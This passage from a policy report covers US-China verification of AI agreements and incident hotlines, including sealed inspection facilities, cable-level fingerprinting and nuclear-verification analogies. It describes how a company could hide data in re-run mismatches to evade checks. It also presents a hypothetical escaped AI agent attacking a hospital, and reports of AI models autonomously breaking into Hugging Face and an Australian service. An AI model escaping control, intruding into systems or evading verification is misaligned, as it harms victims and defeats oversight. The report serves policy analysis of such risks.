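A country in the lead has the most to fear from revealing its methods, since one visit could erase months of its advantage. A country that is behind may be more afraid, as Britain was, of showing how far behind it is. Inspectors who counted chips in China could also expose smuggling routes, which Washington would then try to close, and they might learn which export controls hurt most.

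Mutual inspections would probably teach Washington more than Beijing, because foreigners can already learn a lot about American data centers from newspapers and company filings. During the Cold War, Washington likewise tended to favor inspections while Moscow resisted them. If China refused inspections, that would therefore be weak evidence that it planned to cheat.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that governments could limit the development of superintelligence, even though they probably can't control AI in general. Developing superintelligence would require unusually large data centers, which are easy to recognize, and neither rival's economy would depend on it yet. Governments could protect military secrets by keeping these training sites apart from the computers that run AI for the armed forces. Scher and Thiergart also recommend building AI data centers away from sensitive military installations.

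Separation is a sensible precaution that either government could take before any agreement. But it would not protect training methods, which would be most valuable at these sites. The argument also depends on superintelligence requiring enormous data centers, which becomes less certain as developers need less compute for a given level of ability.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit what they do with AI instead of what they build. A promise not to attack power stations with AI agents needs no inspectors in a data center, because the victim would probably notice an attack. But the victim can respond only after the damage. That may be tolerable for a small intrusion, but not for a system that could give one side a permanent lead.

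### Ways to reveal less

The simplest option is to use a neutral team of inspectors from third countries, who would see everything but report only whether the host was complying. Both governments would have to believe that the team would report cheating and that it contained no spies. This is hard to guarantee, as the CIA's infiltration of the UN teams in Iraq shows.

The two governments could also build monitoring devices together from one simple, public design. Each government would take apart a random sample to look for hidden parts. The host could keep the devices off the internet so they couldn't secretly send information abroad.

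The most sensitive material could go to a sealed computing facility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes one version in which the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, so it can trust the results. The host controls the room around them, blocking radio signals, searching people as they leave, and letting out only an agreed result such as "pass" or "fail".

Even yes-or-no answers can leak secrets if inspectors can ask anything, because 20 answers can identify one possibility among about a million. The two sides would therefore have to limit the number and type of questions. But an inspected government that knows every question in advance can prepare a model to pass, so inspectors would want to keep some questions secret.

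With a cryptographic commitment, the host gives inspectors only a fingerprint of each record, as a developer could do with a model's weights. The inspectors can then detect later changes to the record but can't reconstruct it.

### One check from declaration to verdict

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a check that combines fingerprints with a sealed facility. Suppose a company declares that it uses one of its data centers only to answer customers' questions with an approved model, and agrees to store all data that enters or leaves the building.

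A device on the cables computes a fingerprint of each batch of data and sends it to the inspectors along a separate optical fiber. A splitter on that fiber gives the company a copy of the signal, so it can confirm that the inspectors receive only fingerprints. The inspectors have a dated list of fingerprints, but they can't read anyone's questions.

Months later, the inspectors choose 3,200 fingerprints at random. The company sends the original records to the sealed facility, where a computer recalculates their fingerprints. Any record the company has altered will no longer match. The facility then gives the approved model the recorded questions and compares its answers with the recorded ones. If the company had disguised the results of a secret project as answers, the approved model should fail to reproduce them. If the company misreported 0.1 percent of its records, the sample has a 96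 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Only the verdict leaves the facility. A "fail" should lead to an investigation before anyone accuses the company of cheating, because a broken chip or a lost file could also cause it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors first ask for an explanation. If the explanation doesn't satisfy them, they could demand closer checks and then a temporary halt.

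The check has a serious gap because the facility has to accept small mismatches, as in any re-run, and a dishonest company could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that it could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At a data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the company could then smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days.

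This is the worst case, in which every chip is busy and the company controls every answer. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable would close much of the gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has already published such software for one of its large models.

The design also assumes the cables are the only way for data to leave the building. It checks what leaves, not everything the chips do, so a secret project whose result fits in one sentence, such as a flaw in a rival's software, might still go undetected.

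### What nuclear inspectors can teach

Nuclear researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Washington and Moscow agreed to limit or destroy missiles and bombers, but they never verified that the warheads themselves were dismantled, partly because inspectors might have learned how the weapons worked. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. A future treaty on dismantling warheads would need a way for inspectors to tell a real warhead from a fake without learning its design.

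Many proposals compare the inspected object with a warhead that both sides accept as real. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) is based on a method in which inspectors never measure the secret information. *ZKPs* (2020) describes the idea using radiographic film. The host first exposes two films with the negative image of a warhead and seals them in boxes. The inspectors choose which box goes behind the real warhead and which behind the object they are testing. Radiation then adds each object's positive image, and if both objects match their films, both films turn an even gray that shows nothing.

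A cheating host could prepare one film to match a fake warhead, but the inspectors would have an even chance of putting that film behind the real warhead instead. With fresh films for each test, the host would get through ten tests undetected only about once in a thousand attempts.

The measuring equipment can also leak secrets. Electronic detectors usually contain chips with millions of parts that are too small to check for hidden circuits. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, avoided this by building their circuit from about 500 ordinary electrical parts, with no software. They pass a beam of neutrons through the object, and the circuit counts only those that arrive within agreed time windows. A uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam disguises these counts. The raw signal passes through 15 parts, which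 both sides could examine closely.

In a laboratory test, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium plates, which stood in for a real warhead, from depleted uranium plates, which represented a fake. Plates are much simpler than a warhead, and Kowitt and colleagues have not worked out how to certify the detector, cables and power supply around the circuit.

Inspectors of AI systems can borrow from warhead inspection by comparing objects instead of describing them, as the sealed facility does with a model's answers. Files are easier to compare than warheads because inspectors can compare their digital fingerprints. Inspectors can also use equipment that is physically unable to record more than it should.

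AI inspectors would struggle to find a sample they could trust. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes that inspectors make a surprise visit and take a warhead from a deployed missile, since a country that relies on deterrence has good reason to keep real warheads on its missiles. The closest equivalent in AI is the model that paying customers use, but checking it would not show whether the company was hiding a better one.

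The equipment would also be harder to check. A neutron counter can be built from 500 simple parts, but running a large AI model requires the kind of complicated chips that the nuclear researchers were trying to avoid.

### Who checks the checking device

Any device that protects secrets creates a new problem, because each government has to trust that the other hasn't rigged it. The host could build one that always reports "pass", or the inspecting government could hide a transmitter inside. Joint construction helps, but if someone had tampered with one of 100 devices, a team that took apart 30 would have only a 30 percent chance of finding it.

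Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid using any processor that both sides must trust. Each government uses its own equipment to watch the other's, and passive optical splitters let both read the same signal. Their device also overwrites the parts of each message where someone could hide data, using random numbers that neither side can choose alone, because each government commits to a number before seeing the other's and the device combines the two.

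This is a good answer for the device on the cables, but the sealed facility still needs powerful chips that the inspecting side has to trust. The host can tolerate them if it controls everything that leaves the facility.

Security features inside AI chips would be more convenient, because a chip could confirm what it had run without revealing the model. Nvidia already sells chips with such a feature, called confidential computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit. The pilot shows that a company and a friendly government can work this way, but satisfying two rivals would be much harder.

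*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that current confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a separate tamper-proof device that would store a model's weights and do all the computing inside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also judges that confidential computing on AI chips needs more research before regulators could rely on it. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies. Some hardware flaws cannot be repaired, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

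Sensors outside the chip are easier to replace. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 to test whether the current a chip draws matches the work its owner has declared. A current sensor never reads the model. However, monitoring a chip in a laboratory is much easier than monitoring tens of thousands in a working data center. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their device, but they expect a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

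The most useful test would be for American and Chinese engineers to try to defeat each other's equipment, but none of these projects has done that. Both countries have some expertise to start from, since researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have developed their own method for checking a warhead without revealing its design.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments that don't trust any monitoring device could let each other see all the work done on their chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the power is off. Inspectors would learn very little about models or military work from a data center that isn't running, but the owner would lose everything the chips could have earned. A government might accept this for a small share of its chips or during a short emergency, but probably not for years.

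## Channels and institutions that could keep an agreement working

Governments that agree to inspections still have to decide who arranges the next visit, what counts as a breach and who hears first about a suspected one. An institution settles these questions before a dispute begins. It can be as small as two offices that share a form and a fixed calendar.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to oversee their first limits on nuclear arms. Their delegates met in private at least twice a year, so either side could raise a suspicion without accusing the other in public. In the 1970s the Soviet delegates complained that shelters over American missile silos hid the work underneath, and the United States made the shelters smaller. The commission also wrote detailed procedures for dismantling old weapons, and each side gained a record of how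 the other had answered complaints. But in 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defenses. Despite the regular meetings, the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989.

Governments also have more reason to stay in an institution if they would miss what it gives them. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, exchange messages day and night. Under the New START treaty, they passed on more than 25,000 notices about missiles and bombers. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, it stopped most of these notices but said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches. A launch notice also protects the sender, because the other side might otherwise mistake a test for an attack. Governments are most likely to keep sending messages of this kind during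 a dispute.

### Designing the incident channel

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September would carry similar messages. Bessent called it an "incident line" and said he wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. The fullest public design is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group. The table compares their proposal with what the two governments have announced.

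| Question | IAPS proposal | Announced by the governments |
|---|---|---|
| Who staffs it? | The State Department with CAISI, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration | Not stated |
| What triggers a warning? | An AI failure, misuse or break-in that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | "AI incidents", which neither government has defined |
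| What does the message contain? | Technical facts on a standard form, without blame | Not stated |
| What does the receiver do? | Follows one of three procedures, depending on the case | Not stated |

The gaps in the right-hand column, which EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also noted, remained after the Shenzhen summit. Pearl wrote on 5 December, in *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI ‘Crisis Hotlines’ With China* (2026), that it was unclear whether the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen had produced anything of substance.

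The staffing proposal pairs diplomats, who know how to word a message to a rival, with officials who can understand its technical content. CAISI already has testing agreements with the main American developers, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates Chinese ones, so each could quickly find the right engineer. But the Treasury and China's trade negotiators now lead the AI talks, and neither has model testers on staff.

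Defining an incident will be harder. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, suggest organizing the dialogue around three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Elmgren and Koh also want to cover misuse and malfunctions, so experts in the two countries already agree on at least two of the three categories.

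Their definition is too narrow in one respect. If an AI agent killed a patient in a single hospital, officials could decide that the incident fell below the threshold because it didn't require a "large-scale response". They also want other mechanisms to handle clearly hostile acts by a state, which makes sense once investigators know who was responsible, but nobody will know that on the first day. A lower threshold for optional messages would help with both problems but cause more false alarms.

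### The first day of a hospital breach

Suppose that at 9 a.m. one day in December, doctors in Chengdu lose access to their patients' records. By noon, which is 11 p.m. in Washington, investigators have found an intruder that tries passwords far faster than a person could, and have traced its traffic to rented servers in the United States. The intruder is an AI agent that escaped from an American company's test, but the company has not noticed.

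#### Without the channel

The Chinese Foreign Ministry could telephone the American embassy, where the duty officer probably knows little about AI agents. The existing defense telephone link would be too slow, because a call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. By evening, Chinese leaders would have to judge a break-in that came from American servers and disabled a hospital, with no explanation for it. They might publicly accuse Washington, or order their own hackers to attack the servers, which innocent customers could also be using.

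Rival governments would have some reason to assume that an accident involving military AI was intentional. An official involved in an unofficial US-China dialogue on the subject told DefenseScoop (2024) that people would typically assume this unless the system's owner had prepared enough evidence beforehand to show otherwise.

#### With the channel

At noon a Chinese duty officer could send the times of the break-in, the server addresses and a sample of the intruder's code. An American counterpart could acknowledge the message within minutes, without commenting on it. Before midnight in Chengdu, CAISI could ask the leading developers to search their records, and the company that rents out the servers could disconnect them.

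Finding out whose agent it was may take much longer. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion first, and OpenAI identified its own models about a week after Hugging Face made the attack public, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reported that an outside investigation found in late August that about 1,200 agents had taken part, far more than anyone had suspected. The best American message on the first day would therefore list what Washington knew, what it was still checking and when it would write again, since a confident explanation that turned out to be wrong would make the next one harder to believe.

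#### What the message should contain

A claim of innocence alone would be weak evidence, because an attacker could make the same claim. Suppose Chinese officials begin by thinking that an accident and an attack are equally likely. If 95 percent of governments that had an accident would call it one, and 80 percent of attackers would say the same, hearing the claim would raise the officials' belief in an accident only from 50 to 54 percent.

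Working instructions for stopping the agent are much better evidence of an accident, since an attacker who sent them would ruin its own operation. If 80 percent of governments that had an accident would send them and only 10 percent of attackers would, receiving them raises the recipient's estimated probability of an accident to 89 percent. If no instructions arrive, that probability falls to 18 percent.

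A channel can therefore make an honest government look guilty when that government has nothing to send. If companies traced their agents so slowly that only 20 percent of honest governments could send instructions on the first day, silence would leave the belief at 47 percent, close to where it began. The two governments should agree in advance how long a search normally takes, so that neither gives too much weight to a slow answer.

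In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) identifies the main reason for such silences. Washington can tell Moscow about its missiles because it owns them, but private companies hold the information about AI. Some of this year's break-ins became known only because the companies reported themselves. Al-Sayed goes too far in considering a channel pointless unless governments also regulate the companies, since the hospital's warning would still have reached someone who could get the servers disconnected. But a law requiring developers to report escaped agents within hours would make American messages much more useful.

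If a Chinese AI agent entered an American hospital's computer systems, Beijing might know even less. Anyone can run an open-weight Chinese model on their own computers, so the developer would have no records to search, and the person responsible might live in a third country.

### How earlier channels fared

Washington and Beijing have been setting up crisis lines since 1998. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) finds that China seldom uses them in a crisis. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days. After the Hainan collision in 2001, the Chinese Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, neither the American defense secretary nor the top American general could reach his Chinese counterpart.

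The clearest test came on 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined, according to CNN (2023). Beijing maintained that it was a weather balloon blown off course. Five days later, a Chinese military spokesman said the shootdown had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a conversation, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

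China did accept a call on the same defense line in the autumn of 2020. Its leaders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the American election, and General Mark Milley assured them that this would not happen. Beijing wanted that information urgently, but in 2023 the balloon had already fallen into the sea by then, and a call would mainly have helped Washington calm things down. On this reading, Beijing would be more likely to accept a message that helped it stop an attack on a hospital than one that asked it to stay calm. The evidence is thin, because Freeman and McFarland describe only about half a dozen cases, and calls that go smoothly rarely make the news.

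One main explanation for China's behavior is that its leaders think crisis lines encourage American ships and aircraft to take risks near China, as seatbelts might encourage a reckless driver. This objection is weaker for AI accidents, since a hotline gives an American company little reason to be careless with its AI agents. The other main explanation, which applies fully to AI accidents, is that Chinese officials avoid speaking to foreigners until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

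A written channel would partly solve this problem. Freeman and McFarland take up a suggestion by Christian Ruhl, who studies global risks, for a text line that lets an official acknowledge a message without replying to it. The original hotline between Washington and Moscow also carried text, because leaders wanted time to read and think. According to Lawfare, before the hotline existed, the Soviet embassy had to send its messages through a telegraph runner during the Cuban missile crisis.

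### Whether a standing dialogue would last

A crisis line needs people who keep its definitions and contact lists up to date. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, would give this work to a permanent body with a coordinating group and specialist subgroups. The body would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews are an especially good idea because a government that received a late or misleading warning could ask for an explanation while the evidence was fresh.

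Godek and Elmgren take as a model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss how to keep ships and aircraft from colliding. They conclude that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow in subject, and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks are more than 25 years old, but they did not prevent the Hainan collision three years after they began. The two sides did not meet for more than two years after December 2021, according to VOV World. China suspended the talks in 2022 over American contacts with Taiwan, the South China Morning Post reported, and they resumed in April 2024.

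Regular meetings on a narrow subject therefore did not protect the talks from an unrelated dispute, but they made the talks easier to restart because the officers already had an agenda and a habit of meeting. Freeman and McFarland find the same wider pattern, in which China suspends military contacts in a crisis and negotiates about them again afterwards.

A pause would do more damage to a dialogue on AI. Ships changed little between 2021 and 2024, so the officers could carry on where they had stopped. If an AI dialogue stopped for two years, most of its definitions, tests and contacts would be out of date when it resumed.

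Elmgren and Koh would put the incident channel in civilian agencies, because disputes usually disrupt military contacts first. This is sensible but gives limited protection, since China also suspended talks on climate and law enforcement after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, as Kimmel points out. Godek and Elmgren's plan also includes military subgroups, and a quarrel over Taiwan could easily stop the subgroups' work.

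The IAPS design would be more robust if the two governments separated the warning line from the meetings. They could agree that duty officers will exchange a weekly test message even if ministers stop talking. Neither government has promised this. If Beijing kept sending the messages during its next dispute with Washington, that would be better evidence of commitment than another friendly summit.

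### How ambitious the talks should be

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) of Brookings recommend a modest exchange of technical practice. Specialists would regularly compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, and neither government would demand anything in return for what it shared. They use the word "parallel", borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, for an approach in which each country adopts a safety measure because it wants the measure anyway, without waiting for its rival to do the same. They see the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as an example, because each government already intended to keep humans in control and the two negotiated only when and where to say so.

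Others want much more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and impose modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. Kimmel describes an even more ambitious proposal, Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029.

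The modest approach works only for measures that each side would take alone. A government that already wants its developers to test for biological dangers can use a better test from its rival without trusting the rival. But no government would hold back a decisive model just because it had exchanged useful papers about testing. Kimmel also warns that both governments may want to talk without acting, because a dialogue makes them look responsible.

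Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* accepts that distrust matters but argues that much of the problem lies inside each government, because neither country has an institution that can both evaluate advanced models and make binding decisions about them. CAISI has the most testing expertise in the American government, but its agreements with companies are voluntary and it cannot block a release. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does not test models. The Chinese Foreign Ministry represents the country abroad but cannot give orders to regulators, planners or the armed forces.

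The 2024 Geneva meeting is the main evidence for this view, but accounts of it differ. Asia Society blames the collapse of that channel mostly on both governments' use of generalist diplomats and security officials. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Americans brought technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra (who later joined Anthropic), while the Chinese brought political officials. On either account, the people at the meeting could not have carried out a technical agreement. Better staffing might still not have produced one, because Washington and Beijing also wanted different things from the meeting.

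Weak bureaucracies hinder ambitious agreements more than modest ones. Two specialists can compare tests without much authority, but a limit on training needs an agency that can stop a company. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to combine technical exchanges with political oversight. Kimmel's small poll suggests beginning with software repairs and nuclear risk, the only subjects on which the former American officials saw a better than even chance of productive talks. Six participants in unofficial dialogues, who had seen fewer negotiations fail but probably knew more about AI, were more hopeful about almost every subject.

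### Whether to trade chips for limits

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American negotiators kept chip controls out of the September proposal. The Brookings paper supports this separation, and so does McGuire, even though he wants tighter controls and enforceable limits on AI. Linking the two subjects would let every dispute over chips interrupt the safety talks and give Beijing a reason to withhold cooperation until Washington made concessions. Elmgren and Koh say that China has sought concessions this way before, and think the best protection is for both governments to feel that they need the channel.

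The argument for linkage is that Beijing wants computing power more than it wants safety talks. If it accepted a cap on its models, it would give up something valuable and would probably expect something valuable in return. Chips are among the few things Washington could offer that Beijing might consider a fair exchange.

Rented computing power would suit such a deal better than chips because Washington can cut it off. Suppose a month of access is worth 1 to Beijing, a breach is worth 10, and inspectors would catch a breach immediately half the time. With three years left, a breach would put 36 months of access at risk, an expected loss of 18, so Beijing would have good reason to comply. With one year left, the expected loss would be only 6, less than the breach is worth. The threat of losing access deters a breach only while more than 20 months remain, so the two governments would have to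 renew the deal well before it expired.

Chinese leaders would face a similar problem because they could not be sure that Congress or the next president would keep the access open. They might therefore ask for chips in advance, which would remove the penalty that made the deal attractive to Washington.

Linking AI cooperation to concessions on other issues is worth the risks only for limits that require significant sacrifices. Neither government needs a concession to accept a warning that could save its own hospitals, and making warnings conditional on concessions would make them less reliable. Modest safety talks have already continued despite the November chip rule, but limits on development would probably need a separate negotiation in which both sides could discuss chips openly.

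### What other countries and experts could certify

#### Unofficial expert dialogues

Kimmel cites a count of 12 unofficial AI safety dialogues between China and the West. Scientists and retired officials at these meetings can explore an idea without committing anyone to it. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that researchers at a forum in Shanghai in the spring of 2026 presented a method for spotting early signs that humans were losing control of an AI system.

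Unofficial contacts have sometimes helped in a crisis. Before Milley's call in 2020, they had told the Pentagon what China was afraid of. Experts can tell their own governments that foreign colleagues understand a danger and take it seriously, which officials might doubt if they heard it from a rival ministry. But they can't confirm that the foreign government will act on those colleagues' advice.

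#### Testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024, does not include China. A member that both the United States and China trusted, perhaps Singapore, could test their unreleased models under the same conditions and report whether each had passed. Neither country would hand its best unreleased model to the other, so they can't make this comparison alone. That member's institute would still have to show that it had tested the real models and had not passed on any secrets.

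The testing methods may already be fairly compatible. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark described the lab's results as similar to his company's.

#### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. The United States and China, as recognized nuclear powers, open to inspectors only the civilian sites they choose. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken the rules, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where Washington and Beijing both have a veto. A copy of this arrangement would therefore do little to restrain the two countries that matter most in AI.

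An international inspectorate could be more useful outside the United States and China. Companies rent chips in data centers around the world, and neither Washington nor Beijing has a right to inspect a building in Malaysia or the Gulf. If the host countries joined, the inspectorate could certify that neither rival was hiding a forbidden training run there. Members might still leave, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but a notice period would at least warn the others.

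#### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. Their experts have two years to produce a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

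The UN process could help define human control, which Bessent described in two ways after the Shenzhen summit. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless there are clear limits on which decisions must stay with people. A definition that most countries had accepted would be harder for either rival to reinterpret later. The UN could certify that a government had endorsed the wording, but it could not see what that government's officers did in a war.

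#### Britain's Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. On 5 December, according to Pearl, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, said that Western countries and China could agree on "crisis hotlines and incident reporting, testing and evaluation".

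The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could include China, which the testing network leaves out. But Britain is a close American ally whose testers have already worked with CAISI on a Chinese model, so Beijing may not see it as neutral. Trump's opposition to global regulation would make binding rules unlikely.

Disclosure is the most promising part of the plan, because AI incidents often affect other countries. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, EconoTimes reported. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not cover that case. If Australia and other victims reported such break-ins to a shared register, Beijing could compare their reports with the incidents American companies had admitted, and Washington could do the same with Chinese companies. The register could then certify how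 often each country's companies stay silent about incidents in other countries, which the two rivals can't establish from their own messages.
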